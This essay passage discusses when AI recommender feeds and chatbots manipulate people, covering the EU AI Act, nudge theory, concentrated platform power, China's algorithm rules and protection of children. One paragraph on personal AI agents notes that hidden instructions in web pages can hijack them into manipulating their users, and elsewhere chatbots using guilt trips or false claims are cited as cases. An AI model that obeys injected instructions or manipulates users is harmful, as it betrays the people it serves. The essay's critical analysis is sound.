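The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to an AI system only if it meets three conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
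- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The wording draws on several of the philosophical accounts. Subliminal techniques are hidden, deceptive ones produce false beliefs, and the second condition resembles Sunstein's concern with reflective choice. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, though "effect" seems not to. When the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defended a modest notion of intent, much like the one Carroll and colleagues use, on the grounds that it excludes manipulation by chance. It also warned against tying the ban too closely to covertness, which is often a good indicator of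 manipulation but sometimes a misleading one.

The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, resolve most of this tension. They are not binding, since only the courts can interpret the Act authoritatively. They define "purposefully" by what a technique is designed or objectively aims to do, so the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or by exploiting human feedback, even if nobody wanted it to. The guidelines contrast this with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide.

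An ordinary recommender system is an AI system under the Act, but the ban would rarely apply to it. The operator could argue that users know a feed selects videos for them, and the Act's preamble accepts common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising. Even if a regulator proved that the feed impaired informed decisions, an extra half-hour of cycling videos isn't the significant harm the ban requires. The case would be stronger against a feed that learned to show weight-loss videos to a girl with anorexia. Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it requires the same level of harm.

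A benevolent system would usually escape the prohibition for the same reason, however well it hid its influence. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant. European law therefore doesn't treat helpful manipulation as wrong in itself, at least under this article. The operator would break the rule only if the help caused significant harm, for example if a system that covertly encouraged reconciliation led a woman to return to a violent husband.

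Of the other cases, simple autoplay isn't an AI system because it follows a fixed rule, and neither is a soap opera that people wrote and broadcast. The chatbot that makes false claims could break the law if it persuaded patients to stop treatment, but significant harm from a false statistic about basic income would be hard to prove.

The Digital Services Act, which the Commission has used against TikTok and Meta, is probably a better tool for feeds. It bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even if no significant harm results, but it excludes practices already covered by consumer or data-protection law. It also imposes a duty to reduce systemic risks, which the Commission can enforce without proving that a particular video changed a particular person's decision, which would be difficult. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis,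 who notes that courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement. That question makes little sense when software has aimed the advertisement at one individual at a particular moment.

### How to measure manipulation

If concealment matters, researchers can test how much of an influence survives disclosure. They would tell a randomly chosen half of users about the influence, then compare both halves with people whose feed or chatbot is neutral. Suppose a calmer feed warms feelings towards the other party by 2 degrees when users aren't told about the change and by 0.5 degrees when they are. Then 75% of the effect (1 − 0.5/2) depended on their not knowing.

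*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a related idea to chatbots. The researchers built an interface that reveals a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and they measure changes in people's beliefs to judge whether the disclosure helps. They chose this measure partly because a small, short-term shift in belief can be studied without doing participants lasting harm.

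A disclosure test can miss manipulation that works even when people can see it, as the guilt trip did on Janice. It can also wrongly flag harmless influence, such as good advice, because some people resist any influence once they hear about it. Asking users whether they noticed something is worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that people tend to agree with such questions, and that even a system's designers may not understand what it is doing. They suggest instead measuring how well users understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do.

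Whether people later endorse how they were influenced is a different kind of evidence. Sunstein writes that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often a "justified sense of ex post betrayal", meaning that people feel betrayed, with good reason, when they learn what happened. A platform could ask people in advance how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues consider this promising because it relies on what users say they want, but they note that a platform may profit from ignoring the answers.

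Successful manipulation can make people approve of how it changed them, as in the imaginary case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Researchers could partly correct for this by describing the system and its effects to people who have never used it. If most of them would refuse such a change but those who went through it are pleased, the influence itself may have produced the approval. The approval might also come from experience, as with the man who came to love opera.

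Asking a question can also change the answer. Brown imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. A survey about regret might likewise create some of the regret it records. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking at what people do after they learn how a system works, such as whether they switch it off.

Influence can also be judged by the accuracy of the beliefs it produces, which depends less on anyone's feelings. Researchers should test the conclusions people draw as well as the individual claims, because a list of real plane crashes can still leave someone with a false idea of the danger. For example, they could give some users a calmer feed for a month, then ask them and users of the ordinary feed what share of the other party supports political violence, and compare the answers with good polling.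 Suppose users of the ordinary feed guess 40% and users of the calmer feed guess 15%. If the true figure is 10%, the calmer feed has made people better informed, even though it hid posts from them, but if the true figure is 35%, it has misled them.

This check would also be useful for chatbots, since people who talked to a persuasive AI could hardly tell whether it had misled them. But it works only for questions with a factual answer. It can't assess a change in how warmly people feel toward their political opponents, because no level of warmth is factually correct. It also wouldn't detect the harm when autoplay keeps a viewer up until one in the morning without giving her any false beliefs.

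## May a well-meaning system steer people who did not ask?

The operator of a benevolent system could answer many charges of manipulation by announcing its aims and making only true claims. It would still be steering people who came to watch videos and asked for nothing else. One argument for allowing this starts from the fact that somebody is steering them already:

1. When a video ends, some item must come next.
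2. No order of items is neutral, since every order affects what people watch.
3. The present order serves companies that sell viewers' attention.
4. An order chosen for the viewers' own good would therefore be an improvement, and the operator may adopt it.

The argument adapts one about a cafeteria from Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). A cafeteria director notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put the food she thinks is best for them first, arrange the food at random, try to make everyone as fat as possible, or give people what they would choose on their own. Hardly anyone would defend the random or fattening arrangements. If people's choices depend on the arrangement, she may have no earlier choice to follow, so the last option may be impossible, even though it sounds respectful. Sunstein and Thaler conclude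 that the director cannot avoid some paternalism, which means steering people for their own good without their agreement.

### Testing the argument

An operator can avoid a good deal of steering by turning autoplay off, but the screen will still show a list, and a list needs an order. The operator could leave the screen blank until the viewer types a search, but Sunstein and Thaler object that making people choose is also somewhat paternalistic, because sometimes they don't want to. A tired viewer who just wants something to watch could fairly complain about having to search for it.

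Every order has effects, even when nobody intends it to change the viewer. A chronological feed favours people who post often, so an account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of a follower's feed as one that posts once a day. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017), argue that deliberately shaping people's choices "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced those choices just as strongly. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), Hansen and Jespersen compare ignoring the difference between deliberate and accidental influence to arguing that one may kill people because everyone dies eventually.

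An argument based on the lack of a neutral order would also justify too much. A government could accept the first three steps and conclude that feeds should make people loyal to it, and a church or a bicycle manufacturer could use the same steps to justify promoting its own goal. The lack of a neutral order is compatible with all of these goals, so it isn't a reason to prefer any of them. It does mean that an operator can't escape responsibility by claiming to have no influence. But the operator needs separate reasons to think that its goal is good and that it is entitled to pursue it.

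A critic in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, suspects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of steering the discussion. People tend to accept a question as it is put to them, so someone who hears that steering is unavoidable may discuss which kind is best without asking whether there could be less of it. The operator of a feed can steer less by starting fewer items automatically or by using a simple rule that viewers can predict.

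The claim that recommendations are currently ordered to serve companies is mostly right, but it leaves out that companies need viewers to come back, much as a cafeteria with competitors can't serve healthy food that tastes terrible. The order companies use to sell attention therefore overlaps with the one viewers would like, so a well-meaning operator can't assume that every change it makes is an improvement.

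Making viewers better off doesn't by itself give an operator permission to steer them. Suppose a stranger discovers that a woman's savings earn 1% and, without asking, moves them to an account that earns 4%. She is richer, but she has good reason to be angry. An operator is more like a bank that has to put her money somewhere than like this stranger. We would want the bank to avoid accounts that lose money, but not to invest in political causes that it hopes she will come to support. Similarly, an operator has good reason to avoid starting another video at one in the morning and to keep weight-loss videos away from a girl with anorexia, but it needs a stronger justification for making a viewer fonder of the other political party.

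### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's justification for steering people depends on how it is done and who judges the result. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their costs much. Libertarian paternalism uses nudges for people's own good while leaving them free to refuse. Thaler and Sunstein limit the goals it may serve by requiring that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares this to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets her choose the destination.

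Some steering easily meets this standard. In one of Sunstein's examples, a professor has long intended to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In another, a smoker who wants to quit is glad when gruesome pictures on the packet finally make him do so. A feed that stopped at eleven for a viewer who keeps saying she wants more sleep would be much the same. Such viewers are probably common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a problem with self-control.

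The economist Robert Sugden accepts cases like Ted's but thinks there are too few to support the wider programme. Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. On the narrow reading, a nudge helps people who know they lack self-control and want help. On the wide reading, it serves preferences that people supposedly have but fail to act on because they make mistakes. The wide reading covers many more nudges, but it hardly restrains paternalism, since somebody else must work out what those preferences are.

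Sunstein replied that he and Thaler had always embraced a mild paternalism and that the standard was meant to constrain it. Sugden (2017) defended the original charge in *Better off, as judged by themselves*. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that there may be no hidden preferences to uncover, because behavioural economics, the field on which nudging relies, has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

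Under the narrow reading, an operator could use a feed to encourage sensible bedtimes and perhaps to teach bicycle repair. It could promote political reconciliation only to viewers who wish they were less angry about politics, and it can't assume that everyone who opens YouTube feels that way.

The freedom to refuse is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as Hansen and Jespersen point out, policymakers use nudges in exactly those situations where people tend not to exercise it. A default works partly because few people bother to change it. Steering therefore works better on a more passive viewer, and her leaving it on is weaker evidence that she agrees.

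### When the feed changes the judge

The standard is harder to apply when a nudge creates the preference by which people judge it. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, she is automatically enrolled in an expensive plan with better cover and likes that one just as much, so both defaults make her better off as judged by herself.

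A feed could have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a viewer has no strong feelings about the other political party. Over a year, one feed would make her friendlier to its voters and another a committed opponent. The invented scores show how she might rate each outcome out of ten.

| When she judges | Becoming friendlier | Becoming a committed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before using either feed | 5 | 5 |
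| After a year of the friendly feed | 8 | 2 |
| After a year of the partisan feed | 2 | 8 |

A viewer who starts with no preference between two feeds ends up approving of whichever one she gets, and is relieved to have escaped the other. The operator can't choose between the feeds by consulting her, so it has to rely on its own view of what is good for her.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why asking people beforehand may not solve the problem. She discusses choices such as having a first child or, in her best-known example, becoming a vampire. People can't know in advance what the new life is like, and living it changes what they care about. The vampires all recommend it, but they judge it by what they care about now. Paul suggests that someone can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she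 would become. She can ask this only if she knows she has a choice, so a passive viewer whose feed is slowly reconciling her with her opponents never gets to consider it.

The comparison exaggerates the power of feeds. In the experiment on X, turning on the algorithm changed political opinions only a little, and most people can imagine disliking their opponents slightly less. But when a change is gradual, there is no obvious moment to ask for permission.

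Philosophers have a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a feed stops offering foreign films, a viewer may lose interest in them and report that she is satisfied. Her satisfaction is weak evidence that the feed serves her well, because the narrow selection helped to produce it. Elster distinguishes this process, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberately training oneself to want something different. By that distinction, a viewer who asked for help becoming calmer has a better claim to call the result her own than one who became calmer without noticing.

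Some approval that comes afterwards should count, since many of our tastes began with something another person put in front of us. Sunstein gives the example of Gretchen, who enjoyed high-calorie lunches until her employer moved the salad and fruit to the most visible place in the cafeteria, and who now enjoys the salad and fruit. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test, so the test still rules out some nudges. Sunstein admits that it is not entirely comforting when nudgers succeed by changing what people want, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

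For such cases, Sunstein suggests examining people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people choose when they choose actively. An operator could describe three feeds to several thousand viewers, let them try each for a week, and make the most popular one the default for everyone else. This would be much better than guessing, but people who agree to spend three weeks comparing feeds may be quite unlike people who let the next video play. A week is also too short to show how a feed would affect viewers over a year.

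### Would it still work if people knew?

Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), also adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which rules out any policy that a government is unable or unwilling to defend publicly to the people it governs. A company could apply the same test by asking whether it would state its aim on its home page. It could probably defend showing users fewer insults, but not showing them fewer insults to the candidate it supports.

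Hansen and Jespersen think the publicity principle is not enough of a safeguard, because a policy that officials can defend in public may still work on people who don't notice it. Thaler and Sunstein accept this in the extreme case of subliminal advertising. They think a government should not use it to reduce violent crime, even after announcing that it would, because nobody could monitor the individual messages. Schmidt therefore asks that a watchful person be able, with reasonable effort, to recognise particular nudges and understand their purpose.

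That requirement would be hard for a feed to meet. A diner can see that the salad now comes before the cakes because both are in view, but a viewer can't see the posts that a calmer feed has moved out of her reach. Even if she knows the general policy, she can't tell when it has affected her. An operator could largely solve this by adding a button that shows the same feed without the steering.

Experiments since 2009 mostly contradict the usual excuse for secrecy, which is that disclosure would spoil the effect. The philosopher Luc Bovens made that claim in 2009, when he wrote that these techniques "work best in the dark". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found a medium-sized effect in the other direction, with people more likely to follow a nudge when researchers disclosed it. Paunov, Vogel and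 colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, likewise found that disclosure increased compliance with digital defaults. This may be because people take an open explanation as a recommendation.

This evidence is less relevant to feeds than it appears. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results that Bruns and colleagues combined, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The advantage of disclosure also disappeared when they restricted the analysis to the few studies with a no-nudge group.

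Many participants may not have understood the disclosures either. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that in several studies only about half of them, or fewer, correctly answered simple questions about what they had been told. Suppose a nudge changes the choices of 20 people in 100, and disclosure halves the effect on those who understand it. If half of them understand, the total falls only from 20 to 15, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. One study did find a clear loss: when researchers disclosed a default, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

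These studies didn't test feeds that change opinions over months, but an operator should still find it hard to justify secrecy. Chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories even after announcing that they would try to, and Michaelsen describes experiments in which people thought worse of a nudger when they found out about the nudge afterwards. If disclosure does make a benevolent feed somewhat less effective, Schmidt's argument about public policy seems right here too, that we should accept the loss in order to stop some people from imposing their will on others.

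### Power that nobody granted

An operator could disclose everything, improve viewers' lives by their own standards, and still hold power that nobody gave it. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar consider this the deeper problem with automated influence. They argue that its effect on any one person is usually too small to justify a serious complaint. But a method that is unlikely to sway any one person can reliably sway a population, which gives a few people a troubling degree of power over everyone else. Automated influence can also damage public debate even when it doesn't work, because people who believe that an algorithm controls their opponents have less reason to listen to them.

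Good intentions don't solve this problem. Benn and Lazar argue that if platforms gave people the information that is good for them, whether or not they wanted it, the same few companies would become even more powerful. They are even less keen on giving governments that power.

Schmidt discusses a similar worry using the republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree when someone has power over her that she doesn't control, even if that power is never used. He gives the example of a man who wants to eat less sugar and hands his partner the key to his sweet cupboard. The man can get the key back at 24 hours' notice, so he remains in control even though his partner is interfering with his choices. A viewer who can't take back control of her feed depends on the operator's goodwill, even if the operator is kind.

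Schmidt himself defends nudging by governments. He argues that openness and democratic control put citizens in the man's position, and he compares nudges to car safety rules, which few drivers understand in detail but anyone can look up. He adds that government nudges can counteract those of private companies, which are less accountable.

This argument is persuasive for pensions and school lunches but much less so for political feelings. Car safety rules don't change how people vote on those rules, but a feed that changes how people feel about the parties also changes the voters who are supposed to control it.

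Even a well-meaning operator will make mistakes, and a central system repeats each one to everyone. Suppose 1,000 editors each have an independent 10% chance of giving bad advice about diet. About 100 will mislead their readers, and the other 900 or so can contradict them. A single system with the same error rate has a 10% chance of misleading everyone. The average number of people misled is the same, but people are much less likely to notice when the single system is wrong.

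*Nudge and Democracy* (2011), from the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that democracies discover people's real interests better than even well-meaning technocrats do, because democracies encourage a variety of views. A feed that promoted one idea of the good life would reduce that variety. It might do so unintentionally, since simulated recommender systems with no long-term goal also narrowed what people consumed.

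A benevolent system may not stay benevolent. Twitter changed owners in 2022 without its users being asked. If a system had a 5% chance each year of passing to someone with worse aims, the chance of that happening within 20 years would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The aims could also expand under the same owner. The critic in Cato Unbound recalls that a ban on smoking in aeroplanes once looked like a reasonable compromise, and bans in bars came later. Many people are glad of those bans, so expansion isn't always bad, but accepting a feed's original aims doesn't mean accepting the later ones.

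### When a state defines the good

In September 2021 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, began placing users it knew to be under 14 in a "youth mode". This limited them to 40 minutes a day, between six in the morning and ten at night, and showed them science experiments, museum exhibitions and beautiful scenery. Many parents elsewhere would choose this for their children, and Meta's settlement with the American states also included a daily limit and a night-time block.

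China's regulations on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, apply to adults too. Companies must uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting material that the authorities approve of. They must display such material prominently on home pages and in lists of popular searches. The regulations also include protections that Western critics of feeds have long wanted. For example, users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms that encourage addiction.

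This system is benevolent in outline, and the Communist Party decides what counts as good. A film about a museum and a film praising the country's leaders can both count as positive. Viewers can't vote the Party out, and critics can't freely challenge its choices in the press. An adult's approval of her feed is poor evidence that it serves her, because she has had little chance to see what it leaves out.

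Museum films are good for a child, whoever chose them. But citizens would need some way to keep the museum films and reject the propaganda, and they have none if the Party controls the system.

### Letting viewers and citizens set the goals

An alternative is to ask people what they want. A viewer could tell her feed to teach her bicycle repair, avoid anything upsetting after ten at night and cut down on politics. Steering her towards those goals would be a service she had asked for. Her consent would mean less if the goal were vague, since "keep me well informed" leaves nearly every decision to the operator. Her consent should also expire, because the feed may change what she wants. The operator could ask again every few months and remind her of her earlier answer.

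Many people would never set goals for the system, even if asked. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that only a small minority of users typically adopt the controls that existing feeds offer. The share seems to depend heavily on how easy the control is to find and what it does. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment already used the chronological tab, which was in plain view, and more than three quarters of those in the screen-time experiment used the limits they were offered. Even at the higher rate, the operator would still have to decide what to show the many viewers who set no goals.

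Better controls might help a little. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) presents a feed for the social network Bluesky that displays a person's interests as points on a map. Moving the cursor between two points mixes the corresponding posts. In a test, five researchers each explored the feed for 15 minutes. One liked being able to let a niche interest appear only occasionally, but another, who wanted specific information, found the mixing of little use. The test was too small to show whether ordinary users would use such controls, and a viewer half asleep in front of the television probably wouldn't.

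Citizens could set the default for people who don't choose. A panel of 100 randomly selected adults might hear evidence over several weekends and then recommend what a feed should promote. Their decision would have more authority than an executive's. But if they voted 60 to 40 for showing people more of the other party's views, the 40 would represent millions of viewers who objected. Requiring 80 votes for any goal would protect those viewers better. I expect accuracy and a sensible bedtime would reach 80 votes more easily than political reconciliation. The panel would also need to be independent of the company, which could otherwise get the answer it wanted by choosing the questions and experts.

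A public broadcaster such as the BBC could run the recommender system itself. It would not need to sell attention to advertisers, but it would have to justify its funding by showing that the public used the service, so it might pursue viewing time anyway. Politicians could also pressure it through its budget. These dangers matter less if the public service is one feed among several, because viewers who dislike its idea of what is good can switch to another.

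### Agents that choose for the viewer

Lazar and colleagues propose giving each viewer a personal AI agent that would search many sites for material suited to her and rank it with a language model. The agent would keep a record of what it had already shown her and a written description of her goals, which she could read and correct. She could also ask why it had picked a particular video. A researcher who opens X only because new AI papers appear there could get a digest of papers instead and never see the rest of the feed.

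In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and stresses that they could learn people's values by talking with them instead of recording their behaviour. This would avoid much of the trouble with treating what people watch as evidence of what they want. It would also give the viewer control of her own feed, which seems better than searching for a more trustworthy person to control it.

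The proposal has serious weaknesses. Lazar expects the major platforms to stop agents from browsing their sites. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) concedes that agents might make worse recommendations without data from millions of users. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for them in a web page or post. A hijacked agent that knew a viewer's hopes and weaknesses could manipulate her more effectively than an ordinary feed. Lazar and colleagues take this threat seriously but don't think it is clearly worse than the present situation.

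Sellers will adapt too. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes an "agent attention economy", in which services compete for selection by agents instead of clicks by people. A company that has learned to write irresistible headlines may learn to write descriptions that work just as well on agents. The agent's maker is another risk, because a company that controlled everyone's agents could influence people's lives in more detail than any platform does now.

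Finally, an agent needs instructions, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that some people prefer a feed that requires nothing of them. They see no easy solution. If a viewer gives her agent no instructions, its maker has to write them for her, which again raises the question of whether the agent may steer her. The most defensible default would pursue only goals that almost nobody would reject, such as accuracy and letting her stop watching.

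### Children

Sunstein and Thaler ask whether anyone would object to a primary school that put fruit before the desserts so that pupils ate more apples and fewer Twinkies. They then ask whether the question is fundamentally different for adults. I think it is, because an adult is responsible for her own lunch and can resent a stranger's interest in it, whereas somebody has to take responsibility for what a six-year-old eats and watches.

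Children are also easier to exploit. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) argues that infinite scrolling and autoplay affect them especially strongly because the part of the brain that controls impulses is still developing. He doubts that building ethical principles into recommender systems will be enough to protect children, and calls for regulation and education as well.

The standard "as judged by themselves" gives little guidance for a small child. One could ask what the adult she becomes will think, but her upbringing will influence her answer, just as the two political feeds influenced their viewers' answers in the earlier example. Parents face this problem whatever they do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a way to limit it. He argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices that children will later be entitled to make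 for themselves. By that standard, an operator may steer children towards reading, sleep and knowledge of how different people live, because these leave them with more choices, but it should not steer them towards a party or a religion.

The operator also shouldn't decide what children need, because parents and schools know the child and have to answer for the result. But some parents can't or won't supervise, as the judge in Meta's case feared, so a children's feed still needs protective default settings. Parents should be able to inspect and change them, and a public body should check that the settings do what the company promises.

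The limits should loosen gradually as a child grows up. A fifteen-year-old may want to explore her politics or sexuality without a parent reading her viewing history. She also needs some practice choosing for herself before the restrictions end.
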